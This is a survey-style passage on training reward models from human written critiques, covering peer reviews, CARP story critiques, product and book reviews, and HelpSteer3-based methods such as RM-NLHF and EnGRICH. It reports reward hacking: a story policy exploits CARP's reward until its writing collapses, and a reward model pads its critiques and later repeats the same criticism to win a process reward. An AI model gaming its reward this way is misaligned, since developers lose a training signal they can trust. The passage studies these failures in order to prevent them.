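Evidence is mixed on whether AI involvement changes the verdicts. Emi found that reviews containing more AI text tended to have higher scores. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,000 AI-generated reviews that were more positive and less varied than human ones. In the ICML experiment, however, the policy had almost no effect on scores, which averaged 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy. But both groups used AI, and even the permissive policy didn't allow a model to assess the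 paper, so the experiment provides little evidence about how such assessments affect scores.

AI-written reviews also weaken the case for collecting several critiques of each paper. If three reviewers paste the same paper into the same model, their reviews may share its errors, in which case averaging them is little better than reading one. Their agreement would look like reliability, and the three-part model of scores would attribute it to the paper's quality.

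AI reviews may still be good reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared them with unusually strong reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that the comparison relied partly on ChatGPT as the judge, which may favour reviews that resemble its own thinking. Former editors also chose between the reviews, but Li argues that they hadn't read the papers closely enough to judge scientific depth. In a survey Li cites from another conference, authors preferred AI reviews in more categories than they preferred human ones, but named weak big-picture judgement as one of the AI reviews' main faults.

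Even if King and Worthington are right, AI reviews are a poor reason to collect an archive, because a developer can generate them for any paper with a known model and prompt. The archive is valuable for its human judgements, and unlabelled AI text makes these harder to find. Reviews from before 2023 are the safest source of human judgements, since Shen and Wang found almost no AI text in them, but they reflect older standards and papers.

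### Length, confidence and agreement

Preference annotators have biases too. They favour long and confident answers, and may also favour answers that agree with them. An annotator who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may prefer an answer that says so over one that corrects them. The reward model then learns from a comparison that favours the false answer.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices between chatbot answers, to predict which answer people chose. Using the text alone, none exceeded 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score rose to 0.84 when they also gave each model the answer's length, whether it refused the request, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt.

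This doesn't prove that people choose answers for being long. Each of the four features had a weak effect by itself, and their interactions mattered more. A longer answer may also be better because it covers something the shorter one leaves out. Giving the reward model length as a separate input makes it easier to examine how length affects the score. A developer could hold that input constant when scoring answers, though length could still affect the score through the full text, which the model also receives.

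Length may also affect how people judge critiques. In the ICML experiment, reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated their quality slightly higher. The extra length explained part of the difference in ratings. A developer who uses such ratings to select good critiques could therefore favor long ones.

Written reasons help most with agreement bias. If an annotator writes that an answer "correctly says you can see the wall from the Moon", a fact-checker can spot the mistake and throw out the judgement, but couldn't do so if the annotator had recorded only a choice. Bias towards confident answers is harder to detect, because an annotator may write that an answer "knows what it's talking about" without having checked any of it.

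A bias toward length is even harder to detect, because annotators who like long answers will probably call them "thorough", the same word they would use for an answer that really is thorough. Someone has to compare the two answers to see whether the longer one adds anything. This is easy when the critique says "It mentions the filing deadline, which the other answer leaves out", but if it only says "more detailed", the checker has to look for any additions without guidance.

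### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A critic may give a reason that had little to do with the verdict. Tomkins and colleagues describe a study in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, using false author names and invented, obscure institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went through full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious methodological flaws.

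The reviewers may have disliked the obscure institutions and then looked for respectable objections. The study can't establish this, because it didn't resubmit any papers under prestigious names for comparison. Given how often NeurIPS committees disagreed, a second set of reviewers might have rejected many of the papers anyway. The papers may also have had serious flaws that the original reviewers missed or forgave.

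In that last case, the reasons could be true even if the institution's name influenced the verdict. A reward model can learn from an accurate criticism whatever led the critic to make it. If a reviewer writes that a paper's control group is too small, a statistician can check this without knowing what the reviewer thinks of the institution, but can't do the same for a rejection given without reasons.

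Critics can be biased in which faults they mention, and checking each criticism for accuracy does not remove that bias. Suppose reviewers object to small control groups in papers from unknown colleges but overlook them in papers from famous laboratories. Every objection is accurate, so a fact-checker would keep them all. A reward model trained on these reviews would learn that small control groups are a fault, but it could also learn that they matter less in papers that read like those from famous laboratories.

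Checking whether the name on a paper affects which faults reviewers mention requires looking for objections they didn't make. One way is to take a fault that critics raised in one paper, search for it in others, and compare how often reviewers mentioned it. Another is to show different reviewers the same paper under different names and compare their criticisms as well as their scores. Preference comparisons can show that names affect verdicts in this second test, but critiques can also show which faults reviewers leave out. The missing objections can then be added to the training data.

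## Reading a score out of story critiques and product reviews

The third premise is that judgments of quality can be extracted from critiques reliably and at scale. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested early on that users could give feedback much more efficiently if researchers learned to translate ordinary language into the rigid format required for training a reward model. The first attempts at this translation recorded only how pleased the speaker sounded and what each remark was about.

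### Sentiment about features

Sentiment analysis scores how positive or negative a text is. A single score for a whole critique loses a lot of detail, since "great dialogue, dull plot" may score near zero. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) instead links the sentiment of each remark to the features it concerns, then infers which rewards on those features would explain the sentiment.

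The remarks came from an online game. One player, the learner, steered a robot to pick up coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, without seeing their values. The other player, the teacher, could see the values and sent the learner messages after each of ten rounds. The 104 pairs produced 1,040 messages. The study elicited these critiques, but the teachers could phrase them however they liked.

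The features a remark concerns depend on what kind of remark it is. "Keep it up excellent" is about whatever the learner has just collected. "Top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" names its feature directly. A program sorted the remarks into these kinds and looked for words for colours, shapes and corners. A ready-made sentiment tool then scored each remark from −1 to 1, and the researchers multiplied the score by 30. They assumed that

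sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + error

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the unknown rewards of the features, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the shares of the remark that concern each one. The learner starts with an estimate of 0 for every reward, with a variance of 25. The error has a variance of 0.5. After each remark, the learner updates its estimates by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the game contains only light-blue squares and yellow circles, and the teacher sends three remarks. The remarks and their sentiment scores come from the study.

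1. **"The light-blue squares are high valued" (+13).** The whole remark concerns squares, so their estimated reward rises from 0 to 13 × 25 / (25 + 0.5), or 12.7. The variance of that estimate falls from 25 to 0.49.
2. **"I think Yellow is bad" (−16).** By the same calculation, the estimate for circles falls to −15.7, also with a variance of 0.49.
3. **"Not a good move" (−10).** The learner has just collected one square and one circle, so half of the remark concerns each. The learner expected a sentiment of ½ × 12.7 − ½ × 15.7, or −1.5, and the actual score is 8.5 lower. It is equally sure of both estimates, so it lowers each by the same amount, about a third of the surprise. Squares end at 9.9 and circles at −18.5.

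The learner can now distinguish objects to collect from objects to avoid, although no object is actually worth less than −10. But the third remark also lowered its estimate of squares, though the teacher may have been annoyed only about the circle. To check this, the learner would need a remark about a round with only squares.

Sumers and colleagues call a program that works this way the "literal" learner. Their "pragmatic" learner also treats a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise and lowers the estimated reward of every feature the teacher doesn't mention. The third learner is a small neural network, trained on earlier games, that predicts the rewards directly from the words and the objects collected.

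When 148 new players taught these programs, the literal learner averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, the neural network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners in the first experiment, helped by seeing their own scores, had averaged 44.3%. The neural network did better than the literal learner when both received remarks from many teachers, but it misread unusual remarks, such as complaints about a named feature.

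The pragmatic learner's second assumption fits a teacher who is trying to show where the points are. It would fail on most editors' notes, which rarely mention what already works.

Large language models have since replaced the word lists and sentiment tools. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, asked 26 people to criticise an agent's path across a grid, and had GPT-4o turn each comment into labels marking particular squares as good or bad. After four comments, 25.5% of the learned policies followed the target path exactly. No policy did so when people compared two paths, or when a sentiment tool scored their comments. However, the sentiment tool gave the whole path a single score, which is cruder than what Sumers and colleagues did.

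The new method also had a 0% success rate when people received no advice on how to phrase their comments. One person wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the language model couldn't see the path or the star. Five short instructions raised the accuracy of the labels by 19.1%, to 70.6%. Later language models made fewer errors than GPT-4o in the same experiment, but a better model can't recover information that a critic left out because they assumed the reader already had it. Missing information is a bigger problem for archives than for commissioned comments, because nobody can give phrasing instructions to people who wrote their critiques years ago.

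*Text2Grad* applies a similar idea to text written by a language model. It links each phrase of a critique to the words it is about, then converts these links into rewards for those words instead of one reward for the whole answer.

### Matching critiques to passages

Unlike the game, fiction has no short list of features that everyone can name, and critics disagree about what would belong on one. In 2021, Matiana and colleagues avoided writing such a list by training a model to recognise which critique belongs to which passage. Their model, CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing), is an early example of scoring text with naturally occurring criticism. It learned from 1,378,696 critiques of passages from more than 80,000 unpublished stories, all from the critique community described earlier, where most comments are negative.

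Critics often quote the passage they are discussing, so a model could match critiques to passages by their shared wording without learning anything about criticism. Matiana and colleagues therefore searched each critique for wording shared with its passage and replaced any match of four or more words with a placeholder. They also replaced names with generic ones such as "John0", which removed another clue and protected writers' privacy. Finally, they dropped about 75,000 pairs in which the passage or the critique was under eight characters long, such as the critique "lol".

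CARP has two encoders, language models that turn text into a list of 2,048 numbers. One reads passages and the other reads critiques. Each list defines a direction in space, and the cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. During training, the model receives 2,048 passages with their critiques and has to pair them up. It calculates the probability that critique j belongs to passage i as

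P(j | i) = exp(t × cos(i, j)) / sum over all critiques k of exp(t × cos(i, k))

where t is a number that the model learns, and which controls how sharply it distinguishes between similar critiques. If t is 10 and a passage has similarities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 to three critiques, the first gets a probability of 88%. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the probability of the true critique, and does the same in the other direction, from critiques to passages. This moves a passage and its own critique closer together and pushes the other critiques away.

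On 1,000 pairs held out from training, the largest version of CARP picked the correct match 17.6% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time if the model had to choose among all 1,000. A perfect score is probably unachievable, because a critique such as "I don't understand this sentence" could apply to many passages.

To score a new story, the user writes a critique, such as "This is really exciting", and CARP measures how similar the story is to it. Because small changes in wording can affect the result, the researchers had another model paraphrase the critique four ways and averaged the similarities. The user can change what CARP measures by writing a different critique, without collecting new data.

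The test with 200 paid readers used seven stories and nine ready-made critiques, including "This is boring", "This is too cheery" and "Could use more visual imagery". Readers chose 3.2 critiques per story on average. The researchers turned the votes for each story into a distribution over the nine critiques and compared it with CARP's. For the largest version of CARP, the cosine similarity reached 0.9 on some stories. CARP also matched the readers' choices more closely than three methods based on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. The worst of the three was a GPT-J model trained on the same data to write critiques.

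Seven stories are too few to show how well CARP works on fiction in general. Converting votes into a distribution also exaggerates small differences. If the researchers applied their exponential formula to raw vote counts, as their description implies, a critique with five more votes than another gets about 148 times the other's share. Each story had about 86 readers, so a five-vote gap could easily be due to chance. The result would then depend mostly on whether CARP favoured the readers' most popular critique.

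### A story generator trained on CARP's scores

*Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla et al., 2022) used CARP as a reward model. The policy was a 750-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on five-sentence stories about everyday events. It received the first few words of a story and continued it for up to 60 tokens. The reward was CARP's similarity between the continuation and a chosen description, such as a story with a good main character, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

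This often failed. CARP gave most stories middling scores, so for some descriptions the policy had little to learn from and didn't improve. For others, the policy exploited the reward and its writing collapsed.

Castricato and colleagues responded by replacing the free choice of critique with a few fixed categories. A clustering program sorted about half of CARP's critiques into 91 groups by similarity and left the rest ungrouped. The researchers labelled the groups by hand and picked six that were clearly distinct: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. They then retrained part of CARP on about 1,000 examples of each, so that it gave a clearer signal of a story's category. They also made a version that classified the main character as good, neutral or evil. This version learned from stories that GPT-J had written and classified, not from found critiques.

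Twenty-five paid readers then saw 44 story segments each and chose the label that fit best. The table shows how often they chose the generator's target label. GeDi uses a second model to steer a language model's choice of words, and GPT-NeoX is a 20-billion-parameter language model that received the label in its prompt.

| Generator | Six topics | Good, neutral or evil |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 17% | 33% |
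| GeDi | 37.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| Trained on original CARP | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| Trained on revised CARP | 61.5% | 67.5% |

Training with a critique-based reward therefore controlled the subject of a small model's stories better than prompting did for a much larger model, at least by the standards of 2022. The study was small, with about 30 judgements for each combination of generator and label. Castricato and colleagues chose the six topics because they were easy to tell apart, and they describe the results as something of an upper bound.

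The stories have flaws that the scores don't reflect. The policy trained on the original CARP to write about good characters mentions a homeless person or a homeless shelter in five of its ten printed stories. Helping a homeless man is a good deed, so the policy probably repeated the subject because it scored well. In one of these stories, the man loses his coat and dies, and nobody does anything good. In early experiments, the model also often confused extreme violence with humour. A story printed as an example of imagery is full of imagery, but it uses a made-up word when it describes a creature "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness".

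### Why a match is not a verdict

Castricato and colleagues say their generator was preferred over a language model more than 20 times its size. But the readers only said which label fitted each segment. They weren't asked which story they liked better, so a dull story about a family would count as a success if readers could tell it was about a family.

The same problem starts in CARP's training, which treats any critique of a passage as a correct match for it. One critic may call a descriptive passage "beautifully vivid" while another complains that it has "far too much description". Training moves the passage closer to both critiques, even though they disagree. Training also never compares the quality of two passages. A passage whose only fault is a missing apostrophe and a passage that ruins the whole story count as equally well matched if each is close to its own critique.

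A critique can also fit a passage while missing what is wrong with it. Matiana and colleagues print seven critiques generated by a GPT-J model they trained on their data. In one passage, a woman drives to the beach in a sports car and gets off a motorcycle when she arrives. The generated critique suggests cutting something because it "slows down the pace". Four of the seven suggest a cut, which is common editorial advice and sounds plausible for almost any text.

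A CARP user could get closer to a verdict by subtracting a story's similarity to "This is boring" from its similarity to "This is exciting". That would cancel out some of what the two critiques share, such as a concern with pace. The model learns from critics what people mean by "exciting", but the user still decides that excitement is the goal. For a general verdict, Matiana and colleagues suggest using a smiley face as the critique, because critics in this community often add one when they like a passage. Critics may also add one to soften a complaint, so a developer would need to check whether readers prefer the stories that score highly.

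### Sentiment learned from product reviews

Customer reviews state an overall opinion more often than notes on a passage do. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found that a model could learn to recognise that opinion without seeing any star ratings. They trained a neural network on more than 82 million Amazon reviews, written between 1996 and 2014, to predict each character of the text from those before it. (Strictly, it predicted bytes, the units in which computers store characters.)

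The network stored what it had read in 4,096 internal values, or units, and one of them tracked the sentiment of the review. A classifier that labeled IMDB film reviews positive or negative by whether this unit was above or below a threshold was right 92.3% of the time. A classifier using all 4,096 units was right 92.9% of the time, so that one unit held nearly everything the network had learned about sentiment.

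The unit also affected what the network wrote. When the researchers held it at its positive extreme, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative extreme, complaints about broken products and wasted money. The network had learned to represent reviewers' opinions by predicting their next words, probably because disappointed and delighted customers continue a sentence differently.

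A sentiment score describes the review, not the story or product being reviewed. A developer who scored a policy's stories directly for sentiment would reward cheerful prose and give a fine tragedy a low score. To get a usable reward, the developer must label each story or product with the sentiment of its review, then train a second model to predict that label from the story or product itself.

This method is now mainly of historical interest. In *Beyond Stars*, Zuhir, Salim and colleagues (2025) prompt a large language model to analyse mobile app reviews, because older tools struggle with sarcasm and specialised vocabulary. Their system extracts opinions about particular app features and measures how far a review's text disagrees with its star rating. It helps people read reviews and doesn't train another model.

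### Book reviews as training data for an evaluator

Books are the most promising case for a reward based on product reviews because a model can read the product itself. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) collected 340,000 Goodreads reviews of 600 new novels. They used a language model to sort the opinions in each review under eight headings, including plot, characters, writing and emotional impact. To limit fabrication by the model, they discarded a reorganised review if it still shared less than 40% of its wording with the original after two attempts.

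They then trained NovelCritique, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 176,000 of these reviews covering 450 of the books. Its input is a book's genre and premise, a summary of its plot and characters, and some excerpts. Like a generative reward model, it generates critiques before giving a score.

Yang and Jin made two corrections for reviewers' habits. One addresses the fact that readers with moderate opinions are less likely to write a review. Goodreads also records star ratings from people who write nothing, so Yang and Jin could remove surplus reviews until the mix of ratings among each book's reviews matched the mix among all its ratings. Like the weighting described earlier, this corrects for who writes a review but not for who chose to read the book.

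The other correction adjusts for strict and generous reviewers:

adjusted rating = (rating − reviewer's average) / reviewer's spread × site's spread + site's average

Suppose a strict reader gives three stars on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the site has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A four-star rating from this reader is one standard deviation above their average, so it becomes 4.8, which is one standard deviation above the site's average. Both corrections improved NovelCritique's scores.

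On the remaining 150 books, Yang and Jin measured agreement with readers' average ratings by Kendall's correlation, which compares the order of every pair of books. NovelCritique scored 27.7 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 15.2, the best result from a general-purpose model. If there are no ties, NovelCritique put about 64% of pairs in the same order as readers did and GPT-4o about 58%, where chance is 50%.

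This is better evidence about quality than the CARP test, because readers' ratings measure how much they liked each book. The result is still modest, and part of the advantage may come from learning which genres get high ratings on Goodreads, which would be little help in telling a good romance from a bad one. Yang and Jin also tested NovelCritique without the reorganised text and without each of the two corrections, but they didn't compare it with a model trained on the star ratings alone, so it is unclear how much the reviewers' words contributed. They built NovelCritique as an evaluator and didn't train a policy against it, so its resistance to over-optimisation is unknown.

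### Review text as a preference signal since 2025

Little work from 2025 or 2026 uses the text of product reviews as a reward for training a language model to write. The closest research is on recommender systems, which predict what a particular person will like. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* that most of these systems learn from clicks and purchases, while companies store many written comments without using them. Those comments can contain information that purchases don't, as when someone buys a product repeatedly but writes that it is "slightly sweet for my taste".

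In *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (2025), language models predicted people's ratings less accurately from their past reviews alone than from their past ratings alone, and giving the models both didn't reliably help. The paper suggests that the models failed to use everything in the text. The task also favours ratings, since a person's past ratings are direct evidence of how they will rate in future. The study didn't measure how well reviews explain why a reader gave two stars, which is the information needed to train a policy to write.

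*Reason4Rec* (2025) makes more use of the reasons. It trains a recommender to work out a person's preferences in words before predicting their reaction, and uses the person's own written feedback to guide this reasoning. *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization* (2026) combines text and stars more simply:

score = α × sentiment of the text + (1 − α) × adjusted star rating

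The adjustment accounts for how generously each person usually rates, and α sets how much weight the text gets. The system uses this score to decide which reviews to show a shopper.

A method that works for recommendation may not work for a reward model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who dislikes a series of horror films and writes "Too many jump scares, I prefer psychological horror." A recommender should use that remark to choose films for this person, but a reward model that serves everyone must first distinguish personal taste from flaws in the films.

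## Training reward models with written human critiques

CARP learned which critiques fit a passage, and NovelCritique learned to predict how much readers liked a book. Another line of work, mostly from 2025 and 2026, trains generative reward models, which write their own critique before giving a verdict. If a person has criticised the same piece of work, developers can check whether the model's critique includes the person's points.

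### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When a reward model chooses between two answers, it has only two possible verdicts, so an outcome reward can go to a lucky guess. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where few faulty derivations end in the right number, so a correct answer is good evidence of correct reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found very few correct answers with invalid reasoning on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Developers of maths models often keep lucky guesses out of training by discarding true-or-false questions or turning them into fill-in-the-blank ones, but neither is possible when the task itself is to choose between two answers.

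In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. Answer A lists an economic crisis, social inequality and several other causes, while answer B mostly blames a weak king. The reward model correctly prefers A, but its critique calls both answers factually correct and praises A's structure. The human critic preferred A because B gets the history wrong. An outcome reward still gives the model full marks for choosing A, and a policy trained against this reward model could learn to structure its answers well without correcting their factual errors.

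On HelpSteer3 validation data, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised reward model with seven billion parameters. The paper gives the usual rate as 20–30%, but two of these three figures are higher.

A critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one, so a model that gave a different but equally good reason would have failed. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported a flawed-critique rate of only 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, using reference reasons that Gemini 3 Pro had merged from several annotators' comments. The rate therefore depends heavily on who writes the reference and what counts as a match.

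Lai and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's bad reasons harm the policy trained on it. They compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.7% and 74.1%. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40%. They then trained the same policy against each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's benchmark scores kept improving only with Qwen3-14B. With RRM-32B, the policy clearly over-optimised the reward and its scores collapsed. The two reward models also differ in size and training, so bad reasons may not fully explain the result.

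Across all seven reward models, the policy's average score correlated at 0.947 with the share of HelpSteer3 pairs on which the reward model got both the verdict and the reasons right, and at 0.366 with accuracy alone. Much of that difference comes from RRM-32B. For the other six models, the published figures give correlations of about 0.90 with the combined measure and 0.81 with accuracy alone, so accuracy was a better guide to the policy's score than the 0.366 figure suggests.

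Training with outcome reward can worsen the reasons a model gives for its verdicts. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Neither figure changed much for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

### HelpSteer3 and its paid critics

Most of the human critiques in this research come from HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA commissioned. Two companies, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries (Wang, Zeng et al., *HelpSteer3*, 2025). Each annotator read a request and two AI answers, then wrote 50 to 250 words about each answer. Every critique had to open by calling the response "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" helpful. Annotators were encouraged to check facts online but could not use language models.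 Science and coding tasks went to people with relevant degrees or work experience.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion set of 40,476 pairs covering the same requests and answers. Three to five annotators per pair stated a preference on a scale from −3 to 3 and justified it in 10 to 50 words. The RM-NLHF paper cites this set, while RLBFF, a method described below, uses the longer feedback.

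All of these critiques were elicited from paid annotators, who wrote about requests and answers that NVIDIA chose. They couldn't skip forgettable answers the way unprompted critics do.

The instructions given to HelpSteer3's annotators influenced what they wrote. NVIDIA encouraged those reviewing code to say whether it contained enough explanatory comments, so how often they complained about too few comments partly reflects NVIDIA's priorities. For each answer, the researchers kept only the annotations from the three people who agreed most, because outliers had usually looked mistaken, and they dropped answers on which even those three were far apart. Book reviews or code comments collected elsewhere can be filtered this way only if several critics happened to discuss the same thing. A method that works on HelpSteer3 has therefore been tested on unusually clean critiques.

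### Rewarding a match with the human critique

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* calls its method RM-NLHF. It adds a process reward for making the same main points as the human critic. For each pair of answers, training works as follows:

1. The reward model writes a critique of the two answers and names the better one.
2. GPT-5-mini lists the core points in this critique and in the human one. A core point is a reason strong enough to justify the choice by itself. If the human critic found a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, only that error counts.
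3. GPT-5-mini counts the matches. Praising answer A for detail matches only similar praise of A, not of B.
4. It calculates an overlap score, F1 = 2 × matches / (model's points + human's points).
5. The process reward is 1 if the score is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the human critic made two core points and the model made three. If two points match, the score is 4/5, or 0.8, and the model receives the process reward. If only one matches, the score is 2/5, or 0.4, and the model doesn't receive the reward.

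The combined reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong, and
- 1 + λ × process reward if the verdict is right,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique matters. If λ is 0.5, a right verdict earns 1.5 with a matching critique and 1 without one.

The training algorithm samples eight critiques of the same pair and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight reach the right verdict, an outcome reward gives them equal scores and the model learns nothing from the pair. The process reward can still distinguish critiques that identify the real fault from those that don't.

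The model gets no process reward when its verdict is wrong, however good its critique looks. The researchers reason that a wrong verdict almost always comes with a flawed critique, so if the scorer finds a match with the human critique, it has probably made an error. When they gave process rewards for wrong verdicts too, accuracy fell, and late in training the model's critiques stopped becoming more like the human ones.

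A human critique gives the scoring model information it lacks. The researchers labelled 49 of the reward model's critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini's judgments matched the labels in 24 cases when it saw no human critique, which is about what random guessing would achieve. They matched in 42 cases when it could compare the core points with a human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 to 45. Both improvements are large, although the test is very small.

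Even so, the reward model learned to exploit the process reward. The researchers first measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made, and the model wrote too many criticisms because some were bound to match. They then used F1, which counts every additional point against the model, but in long training runs the model began repeating the same criticism. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini to score any critique that repeats itself 0.

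### Pairs that nobody has criticised

Of the 164,062 pairs in the main training set, only 36,255 had a human critique. The researchers tested using the combined reward where a critique exists and an outcome reward elsewhere. They split HelpSteer3 in half and ignored the critiques in one half. This mixture did worse than using outcome reward for everything, which they attribute to conflicting signals from the two halves.

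*EnGRICH* (2026) reports a milder version of the same result. Limiting critique-based training to the pairs that had critiques gave an average accuracy of 67.4% on seven benchmarks, no better than outcome reward alone. Naturally occurring critiques will cover only part of a training set, so developers who use them would face this problem too.

For pairs without human critiques, RM-NLHF uses a second model, MetaRM, which is a copy of the reward model with an output layer that produces a single number. MetaRM takes the request, the two answers and the reward model's critique, and predicts the combined reward. It is trained on the pairs with human critiques, where researchers can calculate the true combined reward, and then estimates the process reward for the other pairs. RM-NLHF still checks the verdict against the preference label.

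The reward model's critiques change during training, so a MetaRM trained only on early ones becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore update the MetaRM at every step on the reward model's new critiques of the pairs that also have human critiques. This online version beat the simple mixture by about two percentage points with each of two base models. On HelpSteer3 itself, it performed about as well as training with human critiques for every pair.

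### How much the critiques helped

The seven-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model has a reported average accuracy of 0.648 across seven benchmarks, compared with 0.616 for the same model trained without the process reward. The process reward improved accuracy on every benchmark. But the seven printed scores for RM-NLHF average 0.634, so either the reported average or one of the scores is wrong. If the average is wrong, the gain is 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.2.

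The researchers also trained two copies of the same policy for 100 steps, one with each reward model. Four AI judges compared the resulting answers on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests. On average, they preferred the policy trained with RM-NLHF in 52% of cases and the other in 39%, with ties in the rest. The lead ranged from 58% against 34% with one judge to 47% against 42% with another. The preferred policy also wrote shorter answers, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length. No human judges took part, and 100 steps may be too few to reveal over-optimisation.

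Training with human critiques also changed the wording of the model's own critiques. On the HelpSteer3 validation set, the model trained with human critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the model trained on outcomes. It relied more on words like "incorrect" and "unusable", while the outcome-trained model relied more on "comprehensive" and "clear". Some of this may be imitation, since matching the annotators' points probably encourages a model to adopt their vocabulary.

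AI-written critiques can also improve reward models, so these results do not show that the critiques had to come from people. In R-Align, Lai and colleagues give a reward only when the verdict is right and the reasons match a reference. For most of their training data, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference after seeing which answer people had preferred. With this reward, 29% of Qwen3-14B's right verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 47% under outcome reward, and the resulting policy averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks instead of 59.4. Ye, Greenlee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, also found that good AI-written critiques made reward models more accurate and reduced the amount of human data they needed. The RM-NLHF paper itself suggests that human critiques may turn out to be unnecessary. None of these studies trained one reward model on human critiques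 and another on AI critiques of the same answers, which would help settle the question.

### EnGRICH: from critiques to key points

RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a yes or no, so a model that fails to match the critique gets no information about which point it missed. *EnGRICH* keeps the points separate and also uses them to help the reward model when it is not making progress.

A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each human critique into a list of key points that a good critique of those two answers should cover. EnGRICH then trains two helper models. One learns to write such a list from the request and the answers alone, so that it can also produce lists for pairs without a human critique. The other compares the reward model's critique with the list and labels each key point:

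- MATCH if the critique covers it correctly,
- MISSING if the critique leaves it out or covers it only partly, and
- INCORRECT if the critique gets it wrong.

If m, u and e are the numbers of key points with these three labels, the score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the list has five key points, and the critique covers three, omits one and misstates one. The score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or about 0.67. Omitting the misstated point instead would have raised the score to 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75, so the formula gives a model a reason to leave out points it is unsure of. Unlike RM-NLHF's score, the formula doesn't penalize points that aren't on the list, which could have encouraged padding. The trained model's critiques were about as long as those of competing methods, so it doesn't seem to have padded them.

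The combined reward has the same form as before, with Keypoint-F1 in place of the yes-or-no process reward. A wrong verdict still earns 0.

If every critique the reward model samples for a pair reaches the wrong verdict, they all earn 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH then picks one of the failed critiques, shows the model the key points and their labels, and asks for another attempt. It doesn't reveal which answer people preferred, since the model could then just switch its verdict. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one, and the model learns to produce it without the hints.

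EnGRICH used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. It trained two base models in several ways and measured their average accuracy across seven benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Outcome reward only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

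Teaching the smaller model to imitate human critiques made it slightly worse than no training. RM-NLHF barely beat outcome reward on one base model and fell just short of it on the other, a much weaker result than in the RM-NLHF paper. The EnGRICH team ran this comparison with different base models and less data, and had less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own. Still, the benefit of RM-NLHF seems to depend on the setup.

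Removing the Keypoint-F1 reward from EnGRICH on Gemma3-12B lowered average accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points and raised the share of right verdicts with flawed critiques from 17% to 26%. Freezing the model that writes the lists once it had learned from human critiques lowered average accuracy more, by 3.6 points, to below the result for outcome reward. That model normally keeps learning during training, largely from preference labels. On pairs without a human critique, it gets a higher reward when its lists give higher scores to critiques with the right verdict. EnGRICH therefore needed the labels to make the human key points useful on other kinds of data.

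The researchers also trained a small Qwen model for 100 steps with each Gemma3-12B version as the reward model. Outcome reward lowered the Qwen model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 84.8 to 83.7, while EnGRICH raised it to 87.1. On Arena-Hard v2, the score rose from 15.2 before training to 19.2 with outcome reward and 21.4 with EnGRICH.

### Critiques on top of preference labels

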